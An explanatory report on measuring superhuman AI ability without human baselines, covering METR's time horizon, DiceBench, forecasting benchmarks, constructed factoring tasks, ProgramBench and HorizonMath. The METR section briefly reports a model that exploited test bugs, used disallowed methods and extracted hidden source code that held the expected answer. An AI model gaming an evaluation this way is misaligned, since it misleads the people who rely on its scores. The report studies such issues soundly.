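# Benchmarks for tasks humans cannot perform: measuring superhuman ability without a human baseline

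## What a benchmark loses when no human can do the task

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Usually, each system answers the same few hundred or few thousand questions, and a program checks the answers against a key and calculates a percentage score. People write the questions and the key, and their own score on the test gives readers a comparison for the machine's. This works as long as people are better at the tasks than the systems being tested. In mathematics, programming and parts of science, they often no longer are, so benchmark designers have to do without some of what people used to provide.

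In this report, the ground truth is the answer that the scorer treats as correct, though it may be wrong. The human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets on the same tasks under stated conditions. The chance level is the expected score from guessing without using the content of the task. It is 25% on questions with four options and close to zero when the system must write out a long number, so a score of 30% is poor on the first kind of test but may be impressive on the second. The ceiling is the highest score any system could reach, which may be below 100%. If 6 of 100 written-answer questions leave out information that the solver needs, the ceiling is about 94%.

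### The four jobs that people do

People write a benchmark's tasks and supply the ground truth. By doing the tasks themselves, they also show that each one can be solved from the information given, and their results serve as the reference score. People can fail at any one of these four jobs and still do the other three.

Contest mathematics has answer keys, problems that students have solved, and records of their marks, but it lacks a test hard enough for language models. David Manheim observes in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that these models now get perfect scores on the hardest contests that people sit. Burden (2024) explains in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that two systems that both score 99% may still differ in ability if the test cannot separate strong performers. Using models to write new tests has not helped so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked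 models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Manheim imagines a benchmark from 1970 in which grandmasters grade the moves of chess programs. It would have ranked programs well for decades. By the late 1990s, however, the grandmasters' preferred moves were no longer always the winning ones, and a program that found a better move would have lost marks for it. The grandmasters' judgments would have failed as ground truth, even though there were still plenty of positions to set and the grandmasters could still play them.

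A benchmark of open mathematical problems offers no assurance that the problems can be solved. A program can check proposed solutions to some of them, but a score of zero may mean either that the systems are weak or that no solution exists.

AlgoTune, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), measures how much an AI system can speed up numerical programs. The tasks are easy to pose, a working program already exists, and the result can be scored with a correctness test and a clock. In optimisation, a human-written program is a reasonable starting point for comparison, but once a system has beaten it, the human score doesn't show how much more improvement is possible.

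### What "superhuman" can mean

The word "superhuman" covers claims of very different strengths. A system may be better than the average person, most experts, every individual person, or all people working together, including a whole field working over decades. CheXNet, a 2017 system for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, beat three of the four radiologists in its study, which supports a claim about experts, but from a very small sample. Chess engines beat every living player, which supports a claim about every individual. Solving a problem on which generations of mathematicians have failed would support the last and strongest claim.

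A model can outscore human workers but cost far more. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark, well above the average for paid online workers. It made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of roughly $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. Whether that counts as superhuman depends on whether the reader wants to know if a machine can do the task at all or if anyone would pay for it to do so.

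Even a modest claim needs a sound human baseline, and many have lacked one. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, went back to the human scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two families of language-understanding tests on which AI systems had overtaken people. On SuperGLUE the best systems beat the human score on 6 of 10 tasks. The comparison was seldom a fair one:

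- On almost all SuperGLUE tasks the systems answered the full test set and people answered a sample of it. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the sample was 100 questions, or about 3% of the test.
- Pay ran from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and for one task, on which people got 18.2% of the answers wrong, the pay rate is unknown.
- In the first version of SQuAD, the human score came from comparing one worker's answer with the answers of other workers, so a reasonable difference of opinion counted as an error.
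- The ground truth contained mistakes. For one question about what changes an object's motion, the key accepted "Mass of the object" and rejected "The object's mass".

People scored 89.0% on BoolQ, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. But the human score is based on 100 questions, so a rough calculation puts its sampling error alone at about 6 points in either direction. The 3.4-point gap is therefore too small to show that the system outperforms people.

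Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that the language models of 2023 were superhuman, and no evidence that they weren't. Models have improved a great deal since, so the finding is weak evidence about current systems, but the advice for anyone who publishes a human baseline still holds. A team should report how many people took part, how it recruited, trained and paid them, and how it combined their answers. It should also release the individual answers so that others can recalculate the score.

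### METR's time horizon

Measuring people carefully does not solve the problem permanently, as METR's own 50% time horizon shows. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this metric, which is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the expert's working time; the system is usually several times faster.

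METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates human time to the model's chance of success. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) can take this form:

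$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is one half), and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, and estimated its 50% horizon at at least 16 hours. When METR added the model to its public chart on 8 May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

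The trouble is that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on which the model mostly fails as well as tasks on which it mostly succeeds, and the suite has hardly any that a model this strong mostly fails. Suppose *β* is 1, which is roughly what follows from a 16-hour horizon and the 4 hours that Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives for the same model at 80% success. Suppose also that the estimate rested only on the five long tasks, and that each was 16 hours long. Two successes would then put the horizon at about 11 hours, and three would put it at 24, so a bug that changed the result of one task could shift the estimate by that much.

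METR's intervals are wide for the same reason. METR calculates them with a bootstrap, which redraws families of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts, at random and with repeats, and refits the curve to each redraw. If one redraws only the tasks, about one in eight redraws of 228 contains two or fewer of the five long tasks, counting repeats, and about as many contain eight or more. The refitted curves therefore differ most at the long end, where the estimate falls.

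METR's fit uses all 228 tasks, but the shorter ones make the estimate more stable only if the curve keeps its assumed shape at lengths where there is little data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while elsewhere difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

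A human baseline also depends on who is tested. METR's times come from skilled professionals who are new to the task, and Naam reports an estimate that a specialist in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. On that estimate, a 16-hour task might take the right specialist an afternoon. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, shows a larger effect. It defines a model's horizon as the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one. With METR's human results unadjusted, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 444 billion minutes. If better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, it would be 35.9 minutes. The same change moves the post's forecast of when AI reaches human level only from early to late 2026, so a weak baseline may distort the trend much less than the individual figure.

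Even with plenty of long tasks, evaluators would still have to decide which successes to count. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated attempts in which the model exploited bugs in the test or used methods the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR has since added new tasks, and Newsroom America reports that METR estimates some would take people far longer than the original ones. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Strong models can still fail at the longer tasks, but an estimate of how long a person would need is less reliable than a recorded time, and it becomes less reliable as the tasks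 become less like any that someone has finished.

### When experts supply the wrong answer

People who run a benchmark can tell when they are short of tasks, but errors in the ground truth are harder to notice. Manheim considers an AI system that finds a cancer no doctor can see on the scan. If doctors supplied the labels, the scorer marks the system's correct answer wrong.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 scans that uses doctors' readings as the answer key, 50 scans show cancer and the doctors find 40 of them. A system that makes no mistakes disagrees with the doctors on the ten they missed and scores 99%, while a system that copies the doctors, oversights included, scores 100%. The benchmark ranks the worse system first and makes the better one look as if it raises false alarms.

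The ten patients in this case develop a cancer that doctors can diagnose, perhaps a year later, and someone could then go back to the records and correct the labels, though Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. He thinks treatment is the harder case. If a system recommends a drug that doctors believe is harmful, they will reject the advice and the patient will never take the drug, so no later outcome will show who was right. A clinical trial could supply the evidence, but someone would first have to approve a treatment that the experts consider a mistake.

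Manheim concludes that in most domains people will not know when AI systems become superhuman, but he gives exceptions that narrow the claim. Chess programs can play one another, anyone competent to follow a rigorous proof can check it, and self-driving cars have an accident record. Each gives a result that does not depend on an expert's opinion of the answer. These checks also have limits. For example, cars that keep to the speed limit may never show how much safer than people they could be at higher speeds. Still, his argument is strongest where expert opinion is the only check, and benchmark designers can often choose tasks that have another.

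### Setting tasks beyond the experts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, argued for tasks that humans cannot perform in a May 2026 essay. A typical reasoning benchmark has text-only questions, answers that are easy to grade, and tasks that human experts can do within several hours. The essay argues that this combination is obsolete. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed useful for unusually long but is now saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. Designers therefore have to change at least one feature by adding images, setting much longer tasks, accepting answers that are hard to grade, or no longer requiring that human experts do better than the machine.

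The first three options keep people as the standard, which still works for some tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the level Epoch expects of an employee. A designer who wants to know whether AI can do an ordinary office job doesn't need to test beyond human ability.

The fourth option is to set tasks that nobody knows how to do but that are easy to grade. Epoch AI's examples are mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve but whose solutions a program can evaluate, and optimisation tasks, where a system can pass the human result and keep improving. Epoch AI acknowledges that suitable open problems are hard to find, and that a collection of them may not yield a meaningful percentage, since a system may solve one or none. But each problem that a system does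 solve is worth studying on its own.

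## Setting tasks whose answers come from events or from the task's construction

If nobody can do a task, nobody can write its answer key by working through it. A designer can still get reliable ground truth in two ways. They can ask about an event that the system cannot yet see, then record what happens. Or they can choose the answer first and build the task around it, as when a teacher starts from x = 7 and writes an equation with that solution.

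Whether the answer comes from events or from the task's construction, the answer key can be correct even when no expert can solve the task. But a correct key does not show that the task is solvable, meaning that a system could find the answer from the material it receives. Human solvers used to prove this, and few benchmarks of this kind have a good substitute for them.

### Predicting a die roll

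*DiceBench*, a small 2024 benchmark from the AI consultancy becose, asks systems to predict the final number on a rolling die from a phone video. Each video stops exactly half a second before the die comes to rest, after at least two bounces. The dice vary in colour and material, and roll on ten types of surface. Ten videos are public, and becose keeps another 100 private.

The consultancy calls this a "Post-Human Level" benchmark and sets three criteria for one:

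- Each item must contain enough information to do better than random guessing, at least in theory.
- People must score far below the best possible result.
- Each item must have one correct answer that anyone can verify.

A die roll meets the third criterion. Whether it meets the other two depends on how much the video reveals about the result. If it reveals almost nothing, the best possible score is barely above chance, and people already score close to it.

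On the ten public videos, OpenAI's GPT-4o named the right number 33% of the time and people did so 27% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. becose warns that the sample is small and that a habit of favouring certain numbers might explain both scores.

The website also describes the experiment in two different ways. According to the text, GPT-4o made five attempts at each video and three people took part, but according to the results table, GPT-4o made ten attempts and one person went through the set three times. GPT-4o's score of 33% fits the table better, because five attempts at each of ten videos would make 50 answers, and no whole number of correct answers out of 50 comes to 33%. Both accounts give 30 human answers, of which 8 correct would be 27%, so the human score doesn't show which account is right.

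### Why ten videos are too few

GPT-4o's 33% is weaker evidence than the same score on 100 independent answers would be, because ten attempts at one video all concern the same roll. If the model says "four" every time it sees a particular video, it gets all ten right or all ten wrong, and the researcher learns about only one roll. Random guessing would get 33 or more right only about once in 20,000 tries, but that figure assumes the 100 answers are independent.

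A standard correction estimates how many independent answers the data are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{vm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *v* is the number of videos, *m* is the number of attempts at each, and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same video, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always right or wrong together). GPT-4o's 100 answers are equivalent to about 18 independent ones if *ρ* is 0.5, and to ten if *ρ* is 1.

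Now take a system that ignores the video and always says "three". Its score depends only on how many of the ten dice happened to land on three. The probability that at least three of them did is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{10}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^{k} \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{10-k} \approx 0.22$$

A system with no ability scores 30% or more about 22% of the time, and 40% or more about 7% of the time. Chance alone could easily explain both GPT-4o's result and the human one.

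A test needs more videos to detect a weaker ability. The table gives the approximate number of videos at which a system with the stated accuracy would pass 80% of the time. The figures are for one answer per video and a one-sided 5% test, which a pure guesser passes at most 5% of the time.

| True accuracy | Videos needed |
|---|---|
| 33% | 37 |
| 25% | 140 |
| 20% | 810 |
| 18% | 4,900 |

The private set of 100 videos would therefore detect an accuracy of 25% only about two-thirds of the time. It can't reliably detect small abilities, which may be all that is possible on a task this hard.

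### Whether the video contains the answer

A much larger test might still return 16.7%, and nobody could then tell whether the systems were weak or the task was impossible. becose argues that the videos contain all the physical information a prediction needs: momentum, rotation and the properties of the surface. The roll itself does contain that information, but the camera captures only part of it. Odyssey's *Introducing CaliBench* points out that a die roll looks random because it depends sensitively on initial conditions, so very small differences in speed or angle can change the result.

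Suppose a die makes one full turn in its last half second. Neighbouring faces are a quarter-turn apart, so an error of an eighth of a turn can lead the system to predict the wrong face. It has to be that accurate using video at 24 frames a second, without having touched the surface.

Two kinds of evidence would help, but DiceBench offers neither. The simpler is a system that scores clearly above chance on several hundred new videos, with control experiments, such as ending the videos closer to the moment the die comes to rest, to confirm that the system uses the die's motion. The other is a physical estimate, for which researchers could film the same rolls with high-speed cameras, work out how precisely the phone video fixes the die's position and spin, and simulate thousands of rolls consistent with that video. If 40% of the simulated rolls end on the most common face, then 40% is roughly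 the best score anyone could expect on that video. The average over all the videos would estimate the benchmark's ceiling, provided that the simulation handles friction and bouncing correctly.

When people can do a task, showing that they can takes little effort. In the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, the solver looks at a picture and predicts which of three buckets a ball will fall into. Epoch AI reports that three volunteers all scored 100%.

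*Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018) showed that a neural network could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, which eye doctors knew of no way to do. The network was trained on photographs from 284,335 patients, whose records contained the correct answers. On patients it had not seen before, it reached an AUC of 0.97, which means that, given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, it would rank the two correctly about 97% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

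A result like that could come from something incidental, such as a difference between clinics, so later work with other patients matters. Korot and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Sex from Retinal Fundus Photographs Using Automated Deep Learning*, trained a model on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It was right on 86.5% of further photographs from the same study and 78.6% of 252 photographs from a specialist eye centre. At that centre it did much better on healthy eyes (85.4%) than on eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina (69.4%). The signal therefore carried over to a new source of patients, and the pattern of errors suggests that it lies in the fovea. These results prove that the task can be solved at well above chance across the whole set, though not that every photograph contains the answer. Nobody has yet proved that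 the dice task can be solved at well above chance.

### Forecasting public events

DiceBench accepts a single number, so a system that has narrowed a roll down to two faces gets no credit when it picks the wrong one. Forecasting benchmarks avoid this by asking for a probability. The designer writes questions about unresolved events, such as whether a central bank will cut its interest rate by a given date, then collects the forecasts and waits for the outcomes. Since no one knows the outcomes when the system answers, they cannot be in its training data.

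The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *f* is the forecast probability, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *N* is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, because it is 0.5 away from either outcome. Some publications add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so readers need to know which version a publication uses.

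Zero is rarely achievable. If an event has a probability *p* given everything a forecaster could know, the expected score for a forecast *f* is

$$(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first part is the forecaster's error, which is zero when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by stating their honest estimate. The second part is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. For an event with a 70% probability, the best expected score is 0.21. An overconfident forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%.

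Nobody knows *p* for a real event, so a Brier score of 0.10 may be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another. Comparing forecasters therefore requires either giving them the same questions or adjusting their scores for difficulty. Related questions cause the same problem as repeated attempts at one video. Fifty questions about a single election provide far less evidence of skill than fifty independent ones.

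The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *How Well Can Large Language Models Predict the Future?* (October 2025) reports difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. By extending the trend in a straight line, the institute estimated that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

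On that projection, AI forecasters in late 2026 are about as good as the best human forecasters. A projection is weaker evidence than a result, though, and GPT-4.5 is now an old model. When models surpass the best human forecasters, the benchmark will still measure their accuracy, because the answers come from events, but readers will no longer have a human score to help them judge how good a result is. Waiting for events is slow, but some errors can be found sooner, because forecasts that contradict one another cannot all be right.

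### Choosing the answer first

A designer who doesn't want to wait can build the answer into the task. In the standard example, factoring, a computer picks two prime numbers of 150 digits each and multiplies them in a fraction of a second. The task is to recover the two primes from the product, which has about 300 digits. Every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, so the original two are the only correct answer, and a single multiplication checks any proposed answer. The designer doesn't need to know how to solve the task. In 2020, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues used the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core to factor a product about 50 digits shorter, at 250 digits.

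The program that generates the tasks can make as many as the designer wants, and fresh ones for every test. But a fault in that program can make tasks far easier than they look:

- **The primes may be too close together.** Take 10,403, whose square root is just under 102. Since 102² is 10,404, the number equals 102² − 1², which is 101 × 103. This method, due to Fermat, takes one step here. It is just as quick on a 300-digit number if the generator picks a prime and then the next prime after it.
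- **Two tasks may share a prime.** If one task is 10,403 (101 × 103) and another is 10,807 (101 × 107), Euclid's method for finding the largest common divisor returns 101 in four short steps. It is fast on enormous numbers too.
- **The random choices may be predictable.** If the generator starts from the date or the task number, a system that knows the code can run it again and read off the answers.

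In each case the answer key and the system's answers are correct, so nothing in the scores looks wrong, and the designer wrongly concludes that the system can factor hard numbers. The number of digits is a poor guide to difficulty because some long numbers are easy to factor. If a generator picked 300-digit numbers at random instead of multiplying two primes, about half of them would be even and have 2 as an obvious factor.

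A sensible precaution is to try every shortcut the designer knows on every task and discard the tasks that any shortcut solves. Another is to withhold information that the task should require and check whether a solver still succeeds. For example, The Decoder's *Video AI models hit a reasoning ceiling* reports that each puzzle in VBVR, a collection of generated video puzzles, must have a unique solution and must not be solvable from a single still image.

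Factoring automatically meets the requirement of a unique solution, but other tasks may not. A designer who hides a short route in a map of a thousand towns may not notice that the map contains an even shorter one. A scorer that accepts only the hidden route would mark the better answer wrong, so the scorer should measure the length of the proposed route instead of comparing the route with the key.

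### The dispute over ProgramBench

Existing software can also serve as the answer. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asks AI systems to recreate 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the media converter FFmpeg, without seeing their code. The system receives each program's documentation and a compiled copy, which it can run but not read. It has six hours, 1,000 steps and no internet access.

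A hidden set of tests then compares the new program's behaviour with the original's. Half of the tasks have at least 770 tests. An AI agent that could read the source code wrote about 80% of the tests and took the rest from the programs' existing test suites. The team discarded tests that the original program did not pass consistently or that a dummy program could pass. A task counts as resolved only if the new program passes every remaining test.

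None of the nine models in the May 2026 launch results resolved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. About a week later, GPT-5.5 resolved the first task, a terminal animation called cmatrix, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview with John Yang. Yang described cmatrix as one of the easiest tasks in the set.

Yang and colleagues did not test people, but they guess that an average task would take a person or team days, possibly weeks or months. In the interview, Yang said that he could not write FFmpeg from scratch in a month but that a model might. With no human result and a row of zero scores, readers asked whether the tasks were possible at all.

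The team argues that the tasks are "solvable by construction". Every test checks behaviour that is visible from outside the program and the same each time. The system can run the original program with any input, so it can observe anything a test will check. The choice of programming language doesn't matter, because any general-purpose language can reproduce the behaviour of a program written in another. The team also left out programs that need the internet, and supplied images, audio and other files that a system might not be able to make.

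An answer must exist, because the original program is one. But a system may not be able to discover which inputs to try, which is the subject of a forum post called *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* The post gives the hypothetical example of a program with a backdoor, which behaves normally until someone types a secret string. The system could type that string at any time but has no reason to. The post's real example is seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences. It reports that the tests cover two seqtk subcommands, hrum and kfreq, that do not appear in the documentation the system receives.

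Yang and colleagues agree that such a test would penalise a system for missing something it could not have observed. But they say they audited all 200 tasks and found no test that uses an undocumented option or subcommand. Anyone with the files can check this claim. The post names two such subcommands, and confirming either one would disprove it. To defend the audit, the team would have to show where the documentation or the program's help text mentions them. The post doesn't establish how common the problem is, because two subcommands of one program are little evidence about the other 199.

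Even these subcommands may be possible to find by brute force. There are about 11.9 million strings of five lower-case letters, and a script that started seqtk 1,000 times a second would try them all in 3.3 hours, within the six-hour limit. The system would then have to work out what kfreq does. This search would be a poor test of software design, and a model that had memorized seqtk's source code from its training data could skip it.

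Because a system must pass every test to resolve a task, a few unfair tests can make many tasks impossible to resolve as intended. If each test had a 0.1% chance of being unfair, independently of the others, 54% of tasks with 770 tests would contain at least one unfair test. Unfair tests probably cluster in certain programs, which would lower that share, but the highest achievable score for a system working as intended could still be far below 100% even if nearly every test were fair.

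A weaker complaint came from a commenter on the post, who noticed that one task's suite listed 79 tests, about 10% of the total, as ignored because the original program failed them. That reflects poorly on the agent that wrote the tests, but tests the scorer ignores cannot lower anyone's score. The list looks like the result of the team's own filtering.

Results on a similar benchmark show that rebuilding a program from its behaviour is possible in general. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can reimplement entire programs without their source code. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. It rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

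It is harder to say why the same model resolved none of ProgramBench's tasks. MirrorCode allows far more work. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, while Opus 4.7's runs on ProgramBench cost an average of $3.81 per task. Yang and colleagues doubt that ProgramBench's limits held the models back, since the models ended 98.1% of runs themselves by submitting their work. But a model that stops early may still be able to do more when the setup encourages it. The designers of an early version of MirrorCode also picked four programs by hand that seemed feasible for a human engineer under similar constraints, whereas ProgramBench treats any consistent behaviour of the original program as fair to test. Unfair tests, harder programs and less effort could each explain part of the gap, but the two scores alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

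### Other ways to prove that a task is possible

Critics of ProgramBench suggest several repairs. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* proposes giving important tests more weight, letting the system see some test results as it works, and checking that other software that depends on the program still runs. The last idea has the advantage of focusing on behaviour someone actually uses. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* remakes the benchmark with 50 tasks and adds checks for duplicate tests, faulty environments, cheating and unfairness.

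The designers could check solvability directly by recording, for each test, the command that reveals the expected behaviour and the line of documentation or earlier output that would lead a careful solver to try it. They would drop any test for which they could not find both. Doing this for 248,853 tests would be tedious, though an AI system could do the first pass and people could check a sample. The check would show that solvers can find all the information they need, but not that six hours is enough time to put it together.

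Only a complete solution shows that a task can be solved, and asking a person to produce one alone is no longer practical when the work takes months. Some commenters have therefore proposed accepting a solution from people working with the latest AI models. Such a solution proves that the task is possible, whether the ideas came from the people or the AI, provided that they had the same files and limits as the model being tested, had no internet access, and produced a program that passes all the tests.

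The method has drawbacks. A person who already knows the program well may supply facts that the files do not contain, so the designers need to recruit people who don't know it. A team's failure doesn't show that a task is unsolvable, because a later team with a better model may succeed. If the designers keep only the tasks that a team has solved, they also favour work that current AI can nearly do by itself, which the next generation of models may finish within months. They could instead keep the unsolved tasks in a separate group and report a score for each group. A zero on the solved tasks would then be evidence of weakness, while a zero on the unsolved tasks would be ambiguous until some system, with or without a person's help, solved one of them.

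## Using open problems whose solutions a program can check

Unlike a factoring task, where the designer knows the answer and hides it, an open problem has no known answer. A program may still be able to check a proposed one. Researchers call the difference in difficulty between finding a solution and checking it the generator-verifier gap. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check, and the gap is far larger for some problems in research mathematics.

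Nobody has written down a solution to an open problem, so none can be in a model's training data, and any answer that a checking program correctly accepts is new mathematics. But a problem may have no solution, or none in the form that the program can check.

### Three kinds of problem

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems. People have solved 10 of them, and these test whether a system can do this type of work at all. The other 103 have no known solution in the required form. Every answer is Python code that returns a number or a mathematical object, which a program then checks.

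Most of the problems require a closed formula, an exact, finite expression for a number that mathematicians can so far only calculate approximately. For example, anyone can add up enough terms of the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on to get 1.64493, but Euler was the first to show that the exact value is π²/6. One of HorizonMath's targets is a constant called *I*₀, from a calculation with spinors, the objects that physicists use to describe particles such as electrons.

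Other problems require an object that beats a published record. In a difference triangle set, each row is an increasing list of whole numbers that starts at 0, and no difference between two numbers in a row may occur anywhere else in the set. The rows 0, 1, 4 and 0, 2, 7 qualify, because their differences are 1, 3, 4 and 2, 5, 7. HorizonMath includes the problem of finding seven rows of six numbers in which no number is above 111, one less than the record of 112. The checker only has to confirm that 105 differences are distinct. But 105 distinct positive whole numbers must include one that is at least 105, so the record can fall by at most 7.

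In the remaining kind of problem, the object sought may not exist. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 ordered pairs of symbols exactly once. Mathematicians have found pairs of orthogonal squares of order 10, but they don't know whether three squares of that order can all be orthogonal to one another. A program can check three proposed squares in a fraction of a second.

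### From an integral to an accepted formula

The prompt for *I*₀ gives its definition:

$$I_0 = \frac{4\sqrt{2}}{\pi}\int_0^1 \bigl(2E(m)-(1-m)K(m)\bigr)\,\frac{1+\sqrt{m}}{(1+m)^3}\,dm$$

*K* and *E* are the complete elliptic integrals, standard functions that also appear in formulas for the swing of a pendulum and the circumference of an ellipse. A computer can easily calculate that the integral is about 1.77425, but the prompt requires an exact formula. It rules out numerical integration, infinite series, a hard-coded decimal and the same integral rewritten in another form.

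OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro replied with a few lines of code that calculate

$$I_0 = \frac{\Gamma(1/4)^2}{8\sqrt{\pi}} + \frac{\Gamma(3/4)^2}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The two terms are about 0.927037 and 0.847213, which add up to 1.774250. The verifier requires agreement to 20 digits, and Wang and colleagues report agreement to 140. Another AI model then checked the code for forbidden operations, and a human expert confirmed its verdict.

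However many digits agree, this doesn't prove that the formula is exact. In this case there is also a derivation. Some changes of variable turn the integral into

$$I_0 = \frac{8\sqrt{2}}{\pi}\int_0^1 E(1-t^2)\,\frac{1-t^2}{(1+t^2)^3}\,dt$$

This is a fixed multiple, 2√2/π, of the second derivative at *s* = 1 of a function with a known formula:

$$F(s)=\int_0^1 K(1-t^2)\,\frac{s}{s^2+t^2}\,dt=\frac{\pi}{2\sqrt{s^2+1}}\,K\!\left(\frac{1}{s^2+1}\right)$$

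Differentiating the right-hand side twice and setting *s* to 1 removes the integral and leaves

$$I_0 = 2E(1/2)-\tfrac{1}{2}K(1/2)$$

An identity due to Legendre expresses *E*(1/2) in terms of *K*(1/2), which reduces this to

$$I_0=\frac{K(1/2)}{2}+\frac{\pi}{2K(1/2)}$$

Substituting the known value *K*(1/2) = Γ(1/4)²/(4√π) gives the first term of the model's formula. The second follows from the identity Γ(1/4)Γ(3/4) = π√2.

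### How a meaningless formula can match

Two formulas can agree to several digits by chance. For example, π⁴ + π⁵ and e⁶ both begin 403.4287, but the next digit is 7 in the first and 9 in the second. A system that tries enough formulas will find coincidences like this for almost any number.

It doesn't take long to reach a million candidates. Choose one of ten constants, multiply it by a fraction whose top and bottom are whole numbers from 1 to 100, and add one of ten other constants. That makes 10 × 10,000 × 10 formulas, ignoring duplicates. If their values are spread fairly evenly, the expected number of lucky matches is

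$$N \times 10^{-d}$$

where *N* is the number of candidates and *d* is the number of digits that must agree. With a million candidates and five digits, about ten formulas match by luck. With 20 digits, the expected number is one in 100 trillion.

Even 20 matching digits are too few if the formula contains enough adjustable numbers. Four six-digit coefficients allow about 10²⁴ combinations, of which some 10,000 would match 20 digits by chance, and algorithms can find such combinations without trying them all. A match is therefore convincing only when it extends to many more digits than the formula's coefficients contain in total. The formula for *I*₀ easily meets this standard, since it contains only a handful of single-digit numbers and matches 140 digits.

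HorizonMath tries to limit fitting by showing the model few digits of the target. Wang and colleagues say they show at most five significant figures, although they print *I*₀ as 1.77425, which has six. Limiting the digits is a weak defence against any system that can run code, because it can calculate as many as it needs from the definition in the prompt.

The 20-digit comparison is a stronger defence, though the verifier accepts a match on fewer digits when the team has verified fewer than 20 in the reference value. The last defence is a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, which checks each answer for eight forbidden techniques. Some are plain numerical methods, such as adding up the first 10,000 terms of a series. Others are harder to spot, such as renaming the original series by calling a function that computes it, or expressing a constant through a function whose definition already contains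 that constant. The model also has to reject coefficients that look fitted, such as √30261/26, while allowing unproven formulas with small, simple numbers.

One rejected answer concerned the four-dimensional Watson integral, a constant from the theory of random walks. The submitted formula added π/104 to a standard function, and the checker classified this term as a correction chosen to match the digits. That classification appears correct, because the formula gives 0.30986672 and the true value is about 0.30986678.

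But those two numbers agree to only seven digits. Wang and colleagues list the answer among those that passed the numerical test, so the test seems to have been looser than the 20-digit rule, at least in this case. Another listed answer approximates an integral from three sample points, which is also unlikely to give 20 correct digits.

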